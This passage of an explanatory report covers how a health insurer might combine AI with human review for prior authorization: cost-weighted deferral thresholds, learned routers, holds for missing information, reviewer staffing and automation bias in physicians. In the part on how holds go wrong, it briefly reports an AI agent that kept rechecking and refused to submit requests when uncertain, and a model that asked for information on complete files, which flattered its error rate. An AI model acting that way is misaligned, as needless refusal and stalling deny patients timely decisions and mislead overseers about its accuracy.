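| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 8% | 10% | 0.80% |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | 4% | 50% | 2.00% |
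| All causes | 100% | | 5.57% |

The patient's most likely diagnosis is reflux, which carries a 0.1% risk. Including the other possible diagnoses, the patient's actual risk is 5.57%, more than 50 times as high. Aortic dissection accounts for more than a third of that risk, although its probability is only 4%.

Suppose the doctor requests a CT scan to rule out the serious causes, and the insurer covers it when the 30-day risk is at least 2%. If the insurer uses all five probabilities, it approves the scan. If the form has room for only one diagnosis code and the doctor enters reflux, the insurer's rule assigns that code a risk of 0.1%, so the insurer refuses. It also refuses if it receives only the two harmless diagnoses and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%.

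Even with the full list, a rule that requires a serious cause to be more likely than not would wrongly exclude the test, because the three serious causes add up to only 30%. A test for something that kills half the people who have it can be worth paying for at a probability far below 50%.

The insurer doesn't always need the full list to decide correctly. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* recommends reporting how much probability the list leaves out. If the insurer knows that the missing 30% belongs to causes with risks between 10% and 50%, the patient's total risk must be between 3.1% and 15.1%. Both figures are above 2%, so the insurer can approve. Without such a rule, the decision depends on which codes are listed, and a doctor's office could raise the apparent risk to about 18% by listing only the serious causes.

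The weighted average uses the average risk for each diagnosis, which may not fit a particular patient. If a lab result shows that a patient's clot would be unusually dangerous, the table understates the risk, and the weighted average can sometimes be further from the truth than a well-chosen label. A cruder alternative is to count what happened to past patients whose requests had the code for reflux, including those who turned out to have something else. That corrects the 0.1% figure but still assigns the same risk to everyone with that code.

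The same reasoning applies to the MRI patient who may have a weak foot. Suppose the most likely explanation is harmless, but there is a 10% chance that a tumour is pressing on a nerve, and the insurer values the loss of use of her foot at $200,000. If refusing the scan would always lead to that loss when there is a tumour, her R is $20,000. A 2% chance of a wrong refusal then adds $400 to the cost of sending her to a nurse, so the formula favours approving the scan at once. That is probably right for the scan, but the formula leaves out the harm if nobody phones her doctor, so the override for signs of danger still has to come first.

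### Learned deferral

So far, we have assumed that every nurse has the same miss rate. In practice reviewers differ, and the best person for one request may be a poor choice for the next. In learned deferral, developers train a model to choose whether to decide each case itself or pass it to one of several experts.

When all mistakes are equally bad, the ideal rule is to give each case to whichever of the model or the experts is most likely to be right on it (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*). If the model has a 90% chance of being right, one nurse 93% and another 88%, the case goes to the first nurse. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) also allows for fees. Each expert's cost can be a weight for an error plus a fixed fee, much like the insurer's formula.

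An uncertainty threshold uses only the first of these estimates, the model's own. It may send the nurse a case that the nurse finds just as hard, and the review then adds cost without any benefit.

Training usually works as follows:

1. The developers collect cases with known right answers and record what each expert answered.
2. For each case, the model either answers or picks an expert.
3. If the model answers, it incurs a loss of 1 when it's wrong. If it picks an expert, it incurs that expert's cost, which may simply be 1 when the expert is wrong.
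4. The developers adjust the model to reduce the total loss.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) distinguish two versions. Developers can train the classifier and the choice of expert together, or they can start with a fixed classifier and train only the choice of expert. An insurer that buys its AI from a vendor would probably need the second version.

The fourth step is hard because the loss jumps between 0 and 1, while training needs something that changes smoothly, so developers use a substitute. Montreuil and colleagues show that the common substitutes can go wrong when there are many experts. One gives a case that six of eight experts got right seven times the usual weight. Such cases tend to be easy, so the training concentrates on cases where the choice of expert hardly matters. Another substitute rewards one correct expert per case and lowers the scores of other experts who were also right.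 A specialist who is excellent on a few rare cases may then never receive them. Montreuil and colleagues avoid both problems by giving each expert a separate output that estimates only that expert's chance of being right.

The first step is the expensive one for an insurer. Its records normally contain one reviewer's decision on each request, but standard training needs every expert's answer on every case. Having 12 nurses each review 1,000 requests at $25 a review would cost $300,000, not including the cost of establishing the right answers. DeSalvo and colleagues reduce the number of reviews by asking at most one expert about each training case and choosing the cases where the answer would be most informative. Their method matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the queries, but it still requires the right answer for every case.

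### How it compares with thresholds

In the glaucoma tests described earlier, Wundram and Baumgartner also found learned deferral hard to control. They had to train a new model for each setting of the deferral cost, and a slight change in the setting could produce a very different deferral rate. As the learned systems deferred more images, their accuracy on the rest rose at first, then began to fall at about 15% or 40% deferral, depending on the method. With thresholds, a small change sometimes sent every image to the experts, and one of the five uncertainty measures performed worse the more it deferred.

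Yu and colleagues compared costs directly, using a model that predicted the days when the Columbia River would be warm enough to harm salmon. Relative to the cost of a review, they set the cost of a missed warm day at 100 times as much and the cost of a false alarm at three times as much. They describe this ratio as illustrative, and they also varied the cost of a missed day from 1 to 500.

| Method | Average cost per day, in reviews |
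|---|---|
| Chow's rule, using the model's confidence | 0.416 |
| Learned estimate of the model's errors | 0.567 |
| No review, with a prediction threshold adjusted for the costs | 0.596 |
| Learned deferral, two versions | 1.048 and 1.310 |

Both versions of learned deferral did worse than having no reviewers. They were adapted for a fixed classifier and learned from simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time. The learned error estimate ranked the model's mistakes slightly better than confidence did, with an AUC of 0.889 against 0.869, but routing by it still cost more. With these costs, any predicted cool day with more than a 1% chance of error needs a review, and the estimator had only 1,195 examples from which to learn to recognize a risk that small. When Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 other prediction models, the learned estimate beat Chow's rule on six.

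The insurer would have this difficulty with the $6,000 drug. The limit on p for approving the drug automatically is 0.93%, but in 1,000 labelled requests, a p of 1% would produce only about five more failures than a p of 0.5%. Until the insurer has far more data, it would do better to send all requests for the drug to a nurse.

### A router for glaucoma

*MPD2-Router* (Zhan, May 2026) describes a more ambitious system, which decides whether a person should look at a photograph of the retina and, if so, which of 12 readers it should be. A separate classifier, trained only on photographs from China, first estimates the chance of glaucoma. The router then uses eight numbers. Three come from the classifier's output, and the others measure the classifier's uncertainty, the image quality, how unusual the image is, and the size of the "cup", a hollow in the optic disc that glaucoma enlarges.

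One part of the router sets the probability of referring the image, and another divides that probability among the available readers. During training, a missed glaucoma case carried a penalty of 2.0 and a false alarm 1.5, and each reader had a fee. Further penalties kept the number of referrals within a budget and discouraged sending them all to one reader.

The test used 899 photographs from China, India and Singapore. The middle column of the table shows an older, simpler method that estimates separately whether the AI and each reader will be right, then adjusts for cost. The error counts are calculated from the rates Zhan reports.

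| | AI alone | Separate estimates | New router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.5% | 93.7% | 96.0% |
| Photographs sent to a reader | 0% | 38.8% | 43.7% |
| Missed glaucoma (of 133) | 9 | 23 | 15 |
| False alarms (of 766) | 211 | 34 | 21 |
| Average cost, including readers' fees | 0.372 | 0.187 | 0.181 |

The router made the system far more accurate, but it also missed more glaucoma than the AI did alone. The whole gain came from removing 190 false alarms, at the price of six more missed patients. That is an excellent trade if a missed glaucoma is only a third worse than a false alarm, as Zhan's costs assume. If it is more than about 32 times as bad, the AI alone would have been better, even with free readers. (With such costs, of course, the developers would have trained the router differently.)

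The losses also determine which reader is best. One reader caught only 45.6% of glaucoma cases but correctly cleared 98.7% of healthy eyes. Another caught 89.2% and cleared 82.6%. For a photograph with a 10% chance of glaucoma, the first reader is the better choice with the losses Zhan uses. The second is better once a missed case is about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

The larger problem is that only the five readers of the Indian photographs had given actual diagnoses. For the Chinese photographs, Zhan generated seven readers' answers from their measurements of the optic disc and a model of how often they would be right. For Singapore, the answers came from similar photographs with the same true diagnosis. The AI alone was right on only 49.1% of the Singapore photographs, and the router raised accuracy to 92.6% by sending 79.8% of them to these artificial readers. On the Indian photographs,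 the simpler method had the lower total cost, 0.175 against 0.188. Zhan also didn't compare the router with a plain uncertainty threshold, so the study can't show whether an insurer needs a router at all.

### Written thresholds or a learned router

Neither approach is clearly more accurate. Learned deferral has the stronger theoretical case because it accounts for the reviewer as well as the model. It should help most when reviewers differ a lot and several of them have decided many of the same cases. An insurer with 12 similarly trained nurses and one decision per request meets neither condition.

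Written thresholds are much easier to inspect than a learned router. An auditor can check that a request had a p of 7%, that the limit was 9%, and who signed the figures behind that limit. With a learned router, the auditor gets a choice and some scores. This matters because of the insurer's incentives. Under written rules, somebody would have to write down a policy of sending doubtful requests to the reviewer who refuses the most, but a router trained on the insurer's own costs could learn to do this without anybody deciding on it.

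Staff changes are another difficulty. Zhan's router can skip a reader who is away, but its 12 outputs are fixed, so it can't send cases to a thirteenth reader. This may become less of a limitation, as *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists recent work on experts who weren't in the training data and on groups of experts that change over time. A written rule can use the average miss rate for nurses when a new nurse joins, then update her rate as her decisions are audited.

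The insurer can also combine the two by putting learned estimates of p and of each group's error rates into the written formula. The "separate estimates" method in the glaucoma test is close to this, and it came within 0.006 of the new router's total cost. If the insurer still wants a learned router, it is safest to use it within a single route, for example to choose which of several qualified spine physicians gets a request that the written rules have already sent to a specialist.

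## Holding a case for missing information

The cost formula compares reviewers who all work from the same file, so it can't help when the file lacks a fact the decision depends on. If the MRI request gives no dates for the physiotherapy, no reviewer can tell how long the treatment lasted. Somebody has to get the dates, and the insurer has to decide whether they are worth waiting for.

### When to hold

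A hold makes sense only if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

1. Is a specific item missing? The clinic's attendance record is an item. "More clinical information" isn't.
2. Could the item change the decision? If the patient clearly has new weakness, the policy no longer requires six weeks of treatment, so the dates don't matter.
3. Can someone supply it? If the physiotherapy clinic has closed and nobody kept its records, waiting achieves nothing.
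4. Is it safe to wait?

If waiting isn't safe, a clinician should take the case at once. If the answer to any of the other questions is no, the insurer should decide on the evidence it has.

Federal rules contain parts of the same test. Under an older copy of the Code of Federal Regulations, a Medicare Advantage plan can take extra time for some medical evidence if that evidence "may change" a decision to deny. Plans that combine Medicare and Medicaid must show that they need more information and that the extra time is in the patient's interest, according to the legal website FindLaw.

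### What is actually missing

Chen and colleagues sort each document that a policy requires into one of three states. They wrote the scheme for clinics preparing a request, but an insurer can use it too.

| State of the document | What the clinic should do | What the insurer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Present and sufficient | Attach it unchanged | Use it, with no hold |
| Present but insufficient | Tell the ordering doctor what it lacks and get an addendum or another document | Ask for the missing detail, such as the dates of the physiotherapy |
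| Absent | Work with the ordering doctor to get the evidence before submitting | Ask for the document, such as the attendance record |

A document that is present but insufficient is easy to mishandle. Software that only checks whether the file mentions physiotherapy will accept the doctor's letter. If the insurer instead asks for "physiotherapy records", the clinic may well send the same letter again.

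Information missing from a request may also already exist elsewhere. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulated cases, a clinic wants a PET/CT scan to find out how far a patient's lung cancer has spread. The request lacks the pathology report and a statement of how the scan would affect treatment, both of which the insurer requires. The report is already in the clinic's records, so someone only has to attach it, but the doctor still has to write the statement.

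If the insurer paid for the physiotherapy, its own claims records show the date of every visit. A lack of claims doesn't prove there were no visits, because the patient may have paid the clinic herself. The dates could also be on a scanned page that the software misread, a technical failure that a hold can't fix.

Missing information doesn't always justify a hold. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* found that the letters often omitted billing codes and how long the authorization should last, and an insurer may be unable to process a request without these. The study also checked whether the letters cited clinical trials or offered a call with the doctor. Those might make a letter more persuasive, but a case shouldn't be held for them. A simple safeguard is to require whoever starts a hold to enter the criterion that the missing item would settle, and to have the software block the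 hold if there isn't one.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much an answer is expected to reduce losses, and the insurer can compare it with the cost of asking. In an example with invented figures, 60% of MRI requests with missing dates turn out to meet the six-week criterion. As before, a wrong approval loses $600 and a wrong refusal loses $1,000. Asking costs $10 in staff time, and the delay costs the patient the equivalent of $50. An answer comes 80% of the time and settles the case. Otherwise the insurer approves the scan.

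| Choice | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve now | 0.4 × $600 | $240 |
| Refuse now | 0.6 × $1,000 | $600 |
| Hold | $10 + $50 + 0.2 × $240 | $108 |

Holding the case is the best choice by $132. It remains better than approving now as long as the delay costs less than $182. If the $50 delay cost represents five days at $10 a day, the insurer could wait about 18 days before holding became more expensive than approving now.

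For some patients, a hold stops being worthwhile much sooner. The insurer earlier valued the loss of use of a foot at $200,000, so if waiting adds even a 0.1% chance of that loss, the delay has an expected cost of $200, which is enough to rule out a hold. A request with any sign of urgency should therefore go to a clinician, who can ask for the dates by phone while deciding what the patient needs.

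The choice also depends on how often such requests meet the criterion. If 95% did, approving at once would lose only $30 on average, while a hold would lose $66. Holding is better than approving only when the request has more than a 12.5% chance of failing the criterion. With the other original figures unchanged, a hold is still worthwhile even if the clinic replies only 30% of the time.

Searching the insurer's own records before holding a case can also save money. If a search costs $5 and finding the dates would settle the case, searching pays for itself when it finds them in more than about 5% of cases, because each success avoids a $108 hold.

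The weakest assumption is that whether a clinic replies is unrelated to whether its request meets the criterion. A clinic with a perfect attendance record has good reason to send it, so the requests that get no reply may be worse than average. If only 30% of those met the criterion, approving one would lose $420 on average and refusing it would lose $300. But a clinic may just as well fail to reply because it is small and has only one receptionist. The insurer can find out whether the unanswered requests are worse by having staff phone a random sample of those clinics until they get an answer.

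### How to ask

A sound procedure for the invented insurer would look like this:

1. Staff search the records the insurer already holds, including claims and earlier requests.
2. The system finishes checking every criterion before anyone writes to the clinic, so that one message can ask for everything.
3. The message names the exact item, the criterion it would settle and any alternative the insurer accepts.
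4. It gives a deadline that leaves time to decide. With a legal limit of seven days, the insurer might allow four for the reply, or one day at most if the request is urgent.
5. One member of staff owns the hold, and phones the clinic before the deadline if nothing has arrived.
6. The message states what will happen if nobody replies.
7. When the item arrives, the system checks the whole request again the same day, including for signs of danger.

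Listing in advance the information each criterion requires helps with the second step, because the models that Hölter and colleagues tested detected more missing details when they had such a list.

The simulated insurer in *χ-Bench* has a standard letter for this purpose, which lists the missing items and gives a deadline. For the MRI request, the message might read:

> Please send the physiotherapy clinic's attendance record with the visit dates. Section 2.1 of our spine imaging policy requires six weeks of treatment, and your letter gives no dates. If the patient exercised at home instead, please send the exercise plan and the follow-up note. If she has new weakness, phone us today and don't wait for the record. Please reply by 27 November. If we don't hear from you by then, a physician will decide using the documents we have.

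The last sentence requires the insurer to have a person decide. If the insurer refused these cases automatically, patients would suffer for their clinic's incomplete paperwork. If it approved them automatically, clinics would soon learn that leaving out the dates is the easiest way to get a scan. A physician can look at the rest of the file and, in the calculation above, approves. The insurer should recheck that default once it knows how cases turn out when the clinic doesn't reply.

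### The clock during a hold

An insurer can't stop its legal deadline simply by marking a request as incomplete. What happens depends on the kind of plan.

*Claims procedure*, a federal regulation in the eCFR, sets the time limits for employer health plans. The time limit starts when the request arrives, even if necessary information is missing. The plan normally has 15 days to decide on care the patient hasn't yet had. It may extend that once, by up to 15 days, for reasons beyond its control. If the reason is missing information, the plan must send a notice describing exactly what is needed and give the patient at least 45 days to provide it. The time limit pauses from the day the plan sends the notice until the patient responds.

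Suppose an employer plan receives the MRI request on 1 June, sends a notice on 5 June and gets the dates on 25 June. The patient has waited 24 days, but only four count toward the plan's deadline. A plan with a backlog can therefore gain time by asking a question.

Medicaid managed care plans cannot pause the deadline while they wait for missing information, but they can extend it. *Coverage and authorization of services* in the eCFR gives them up to seven days to decide a standard request, plus up to 14 more if the patient or provider asks. A plan can also extend the deadline by the same amount on its own initiative if it can justify to the state why it needs more information and how the extension helps the patient. According to the National Health Law Program's *Prior Authorization and Medicaid* (2025), a plan that takes extra time tells the patient why and explains the right to appeal.

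Medicare Advantage plans can also add up to 14 days, but missing evidence justifies the extension only if it is medical evidence from a provider that has no contract with the plan. If the physiotherapy clinic is in the plan's network, its missing attendance record wouldn't qualify, although the patient could still ask for more time. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Oklahoma gives doctors a simpler version of the rule in *We're Reducing Prior Authorization Response Times for Medicare Members* (2025), saying that it may take the extra days when it requests additional clinical information.

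| Type of plan | Standard request with information missing | Urgent request with information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Employer plan | One extension of up to 15 days, and the clock pauses until the patient responds | The plan asks within 24 hours, allows at least 48 hours for the reply, and decides within 48 hours of the reply or the end of that period |
| Medicaid managed care | Up to 14 more days, with no pause | Up to 14 more days |
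| Medicare Advantage | Up to 14 more days, on limited grounds | Up to 14 more days, on similar grounds |

The time limits in the urgent column should concern an insurer more than those in the standard column. An employer plan that takes all the time allowed and gives the minimum period for a reply can take five days to decide an incomplete urgent request. Medicaid and Medicare Advantage plans can extend their 72-hour limits to 17 days, in Medicare Advantage's case under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Timeframes and notice requirements for expedited organization determinations*. Both sets of rules also require a decision as quickly as the patient's health demands, so the 17-day maximum is a poor target. The invented insurer doesn't use the extension for urgent requests unless the patient asks for it.

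### Whether language models notice the gap

All this depends on the system recognising that information is missing. In *PSEBench*, Han, Young and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on a similar task, deciding whether a hospital must report an incident under Minnesota's rules. In 1,362 of the 5,074 synthetic cases, they withheld a fact needed for the answer. The model could question a simulated records system before answering. In another 257 cases, the facts were complete but the policy didn't cover the situation or contradicted itself, and the right response was to pass the case to a person.

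| Model | Never asked, with a decisive fact missing | Passed the case on, with the policy unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.7% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2% | 26.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | 99.7% | 0.0% |

The 2026 models from Google and OpenAI did much better than the 2025 models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Medical training didn't help, as all three medical models answered almost every incomplete case without asking anything. Llama, a small model, asked about as often as GPT-5.5 but usually about the wrong thing. On a 100-point measure of how well the questions matched the missing facts, Llama scored 24.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 77.3.

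GPT-5 asked questions in nearly three-quarters of the incomplete cases but hardly ever detected that a policy was unclear. An insurer therefore has to test a model's handling of missing facts and ambiguous rules separately. It should also expect real holds to be harder than the simulated ones, because the simulated records system responded at once and a physiotherapy clinic may take a week.

Other models request information too often. In Yang and Wu's tests, Qwen requested more information for half of the complete files, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. When it had the option to request information, Qwen also no longer made 43 of the 105 correct diagnoses it had made without that option, though it gained some in other cases.

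The answers didn't clearly help either. When Qwen chose which fact to see next, it made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time, compared with 57.1% when it saw a random fact. Its diagnoses were right 64.8% of the time with the fact it chose and 66.7% with the random one. With only 105 comparisons, even the difference in how often it made a diagnosis is uncertain. Still, new information may make a system more likely to decide without making it more accurate, which is another reason to check the whole request again when an item arrives.

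A system that notices missing information still has to obtain it. In *χ-Bench*, agents completed 37.8% of the clinic-side tasks that were ready to submit, but only 1.6% of those returned for more documents and 2.2% of those that required the clinic to gather more evidence.

An insurer can build its own test by removing facts from old requests. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) did this with 50 health conversations, cutting the second half of the person's last message and counting confident answers that ignored the gap. It also checked whether each shortened message still contained enough to answer. That check is worth copying because a system that correctly decides a case despite a gap hasn't made a mistake. People should grade at least some of the results, since apparent safety in that study varied with who judged the answers.

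### How holds go wrong

The most familiar failure is asking for missing information one item at a time. The insurer asks for the dates and, when they arrive, asks for the exercise plan. If each request has an 80% chance of a reply, only 51% of cases get through three rounds. The insurer can track the share of held cases with more than one request, then check how many of the later items were already missing on the first day and should have been in the first request.

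When nobody replies to a request for missing information, a hold can become a refusal that no clinician made. If all 500 of the invented insurer's monthly holds were like the MRI request, 100 would get no reply. Refusing those would wrongly refuse 60 patients, assuming that requests without a reply are as likely to be justified as the rest. These refusals may not appear in the statistics if the software labels them "closed, incomplete". The measure to watch is therefore the share of unanswered holds that end without an approval, whatever the label. Public figures don't include it, as Medicaid managed care plans must now publish the percentage of requests approved after an extension, but not the percentage refused after one.

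Unnecessary holds are harder to see because they make the system look better. Suppose the AI would get 80 of 1,000 requests wrong, as in the earlier invented example, and the insurer holds the 200 most doubtful ones, including 50 of the errors. The error rate falls from 8% of all requests to 3.75% of the remaining 800, although no decision has become more accurate. In a real example from Yang and Wu's results, Qwen's rate of wrong diagnoses on complete files was 14 percentage points lower when it had the option to ask, although no information was missing.

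AI agents can also get stuck checking. When Chen and colleagues gave an agent their handbook of rules and procedures, it sometimes kept verifying a clinic's request and refused to submit it when uncertain. Staff may do something similar if their managers count mistakes but not delays.

To estimate how many holds are unnecessary, the insurer can give clinicians a random sample of held files, as they stood when the hold began and mixed with ordinary ones. The unnecessary hold rate is the share of held files that the clinicians could properly have decided. Counting how often the missing item left the decision unchanged would wrongly include some worthwhile holds. In the MRI example, the hold is worthwhile even though 60% of the answers confirm that the patient qualifies, which leads the insurer to approve the scan as it would have done without asking. The insurer should also look at when holds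 begin. If many start the day before a deadline, staff are probably using them to get more time.

Delays do the most harm in urgent cases, but a few long ones barely affect the averages. If 99 urgent requests take one day and one takes 17, the median is one day and the mean is 1.16. Medicaid managed care plans must publish both figures, but neither would reveal the 17-day wait. The insurer needs a daily list of every urgent request on hold, sorted with the longest wait first and showing the time since a clinician last read each file.

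That list will miss patients whose requests nobody marked as urgent. To find them, the insurer can search its claims for emergency visits and hospital admissions that began during a hold, and have a clinician read each file. Some of those patients would have gone to hospital even without the hold. But if the file shows that the physiotherapist's note about a weak foot arrived on Tuesday and nobody opened it until Friday, the insurer can see that its seventh step failed.

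## Organising human review

Every calculation so far assumes that a nurse has time to read each request sent to her and makes her own decision. But an insurer can choose sensible thresholds and still fail patients if its reviewers have too many cases or accept whatever the system suggests.

### Staffing before thresholds

The invented insurer sends 3,000 requests a month to clinical review, which is 150 on each of 20 working days. Its eight nurses can each finish 21 a day, or 168 together. (All the insurer's figures in this section are invented.)

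Suppose the insurer adopts a stricter threshold that sends the nurses 3,600 requests a month. That is 180 each working day, 12 more than the team can finish, so after a month the backlog reaches 240 and a new request waits about a day and a half. If every request has a legal limit of seven days, or five working days, and the nurses work in order of arrival, the wait reaches the limit after 70 working days. After that, nearly every decision is late. A manager who tracks only missed deadlines gets no warning for more than three months.

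The nurses may also speed up, so that the backlog never appears. To finish 180 requests, each nurse has to do 22.5 a day, spending about 21 minutes on each one instead of 23. The difference seems small, but no report will show what the nurses stopped reading to save that time.

A ninth nurse would raise capacity to 189 requests a day, but it would fall to 168 whenever one nurse was away. The insurer therefore needs ten nurses for the stricter threshold. Its original staffing was already tight, since with one nurse away the other seven can finish only 147 of the 150 daily requests. The 3,000 also counts only requests that go to a nurse first. If a fifth of the 500 monthly holds later go to a nurse, that adds another five requests a day.

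### Why waits grow before the team is full

A team with spare capacity on average can still have a queue, because staff can't use spare time from a quiet day on a busy one. Suppose 210 requests arrive on Monday and 135 on each of the other four days, an average of 150 a day. The nurses can finish 168 a day, so they carry 42 over to Tuesday and nine to Wednesday, when they catch up. Their spare time on Thursday doesn't shorten the wait for Monday's patients.

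Queueing theory has a simple formula for this. If requests arrive at random, review times vary at random, and the whole team counts as one very fast reviewer, the average time from arrival to decision is

T = 1 / (capacity − arrivals),

in working days. The table uses a capacity of 168 and an eight-hour day.

| Requests arriving per day | Share of capacity | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
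| 150 | 89% | 27 minutes |
| 160 | 95% | 1 hour |
| 165 | 98% | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 167 | 99% | 8 hours |
| 180 | 107% | Keeps growing |

Going from 150 requests to 165 adds 10% to the work but makes the average time six times as long. Real waits will be longer because requests arrive in bunches, nurses fall ill, and one nurse takes 23 minutes over a file even when there is no queue. But waits still rise steeply as a team nears capacity, so a team running at 98% of capacity is understaffed, even if its manager considers it efficient.

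### Ranking the queue

Order of arrival is simple, but it ignores how much harm each wait does. The insurer could instead rank requests as follows:

1. Urgent requests that the system can't approve, and any request with a sign of danger, skip the nurses and go to a specialist the same day. The specialist takes signs of danger first, then the earliest deadline.
2. For every other request, the software works out the latest time a nurse can safely start. This is the deadline minus the time that later steps may take.
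3. If nobody has read a request for two working days, a nurse checks it quickly for signs of danger, however distant its deadline.

The second rule matters because nurses can't refuse requests. If the specialists' queue is two days long, a request due on Wednesday that will probably need a specialist is more urgent than one due on Tuesday that a nurse can approve.

The third rule exists because legal deadlines depend on the patient's plan, not on how ill the patient is. Sorting by deadline alone would keep putting patients on federal marketplace plans last, because those plans have longer limits for standard requests. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for chronic diseases. In its design, a patient who has gone too long without improving moves up the list for a clinician's review, as do patients whose cases are risky or uncertain.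 The paper's simulations used synthetic patients and didn't test that rule.

Ranking requests can't make up for a shortage of nurses. In an overloaded team, strict deadline order may even make things worse, because the nurses spend each day on requests that are about to be late while newer ones wait. The insurer has to decide in advance what to relax when the nurses can't keep up, such as the threshold for sending requests to them.

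### Deferral to busy experts

Most research on deferral assumes a fixed penalty for asking a person. Some earlier work set a workload limit for each expert, but *To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models the queue of questions awaiting review. A language model answers a stream of questions, and the system either accepts each answer or sends it to human experts, who may already have others waiting. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The queue holds at most eight questions, and the experts have a 35% chance of finishing one in each round.

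The system measures confidence by counting how many of 20 repeated answers agree. At first it has no estimate of the model's accuracy at each level of agreement, and it can estimate this only from the answers it defers, after an expert has reviewed them. Each review therefore provides data for these estimates, but requesting one lengthens the queue.

The method, called KL-PBD, works like this:

1. For each level of agreement, it makes a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, based on the completed reviews. With few reviews, the estimate is very low.
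2. It calculates the full cost of one more review, M. This is the fee plus the extra waiting that the review will cause for later questions.
3. It defers the answer if the estimated accuracy is below 1 − M/c, where c is the cost of a wrong answer.

With no penalty for waiting, this is Chow's rule again, and the system should defer any answer less than 75% likely to be right. The waiting penalty lowers that limit to at most about 69% when the queue is empty, and further as the queue grows.

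The low estimates in the first step prevent the system from ending human review too early. With plain averages, a few early reviews that happen to go well could lead it to classify a level of agreement as safe and stop deferring those answers. Without further reviews, the error would go undetected.

Saketos and colleagues prove that the extra loss from learning grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of questions, when the accuracies aren't too close to the limits. No method can do much better. They ran simulations with small Qwen models on mathematics and medical exam questions. Ignoring the queue led to large losses whenever the experts couldn't keep up. On the medical questions, agreement was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Even when all 20 answers matched, the two models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A method that took the agreement score at face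 value had 20 to 65 times the extra loss of the best version of KL-PBD. On the mathematics questions, where agreement was more informative, this method worked about as well as the basic version of KL-PBD.

These simulations assume that experts are always right and that delay is equally harmful for every question. Neither assumption holds for an insurer. But the central result is easy to apply to the earlier cost formula, in which a nurse's review of a scan cost $25 and the limit for automatic approval was a 9.0% chance of failing the criteria. If the queue is long enough that one more review causes $25 worth of delay for other patients, the total cost of that review is $50, and the limit rises to 14.0%.

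This conflicts with the earlier warning about lowering thresholds to clear a backlog, but both can be right if the insurer writes the adjustment down beforehand. The medical director could sign two limits for approving scans without review, 9% normally and 14% when the backlog passes a stated size. Surgery requests would always go to a specialist. Two patients with similar scan requests might then be treated differently, but the one who applied on a busy day would be approved without review. If the higher limit applies most weeks, the insurer has too few nurses.

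### Whether review changes decisions

Even a fully staffed review team adds nothing if it always agrees with the system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, and several recent experiments have measured it in doctors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted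 difference of 14 points. The difference was presumably larger on the three cases with flawed recommendations, since the scores also include the three with sound ones. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what happens when a system cites sources for its answer. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw the system's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

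The average hides two kinds of behaviour that an insurer should measure separately.

| Situation | All decisions | No citation seemed to support the system | At least one seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: physician switched | 64.3% | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| Physician right, system wrong: physician held firm | 64.6% | 92.0% | 34.8% |

The bottom row is based on only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so some physicians may have judged a citation supportive because they had already found the answer convincing. Still, the pattern is worrying for prior authorization, where the system's main output is a finding with a quotation attached. For example, a nurse might see the finding "six weeks of treatment: met" next to the quotation "completed physical therapy without relief", which looks supportive but doesn't state how long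 the treatment lasted.

The effect could be large for the insurer, whose nurses miss 20% of failing requests when they judge alone. If the system wrongly suggested approving those requests and the nurses kept to their correct judgements only 64.6% of the time, like the dermatologists, they would miss about 48%. In the cost formula, the limit for automatic approval of a scan would then rise from 9.0% to 13.6%, because a review that catches fewer failing requests is worth its cost in fewer cases.

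The strength of bias varies between settings. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with a cut-off at 25%. Wrong advice moved them from the correct side of the cut-off to the wrong side in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so this rate isn't comparable with the rates above. Good advice moved them in the right direction 29 times, so on this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good.

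These participants were all making diagnoses, and none had a queue of coverage requests to clear. An insurer's nurses know the criteria better than a newcomer would expect from the AI's suggestions, but they also see similar files all day, and it's hard to say which matters more.

### When the system chooses the mix of cases

A reviewer can go wrong even without seeing the system's answer, because the system selects which cases she gets. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied this in two steps in *Too Much of the Same*.

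Pesenti and colleagues first tested three methods for deferring chest X-rays to a person. The rarer label made up only 3.2% of the training set. When the systems deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the images with that label. In datasets where the researchers made one class rarer in training, that class dominated the deferred cases, reaching about 90% of them in some tests.

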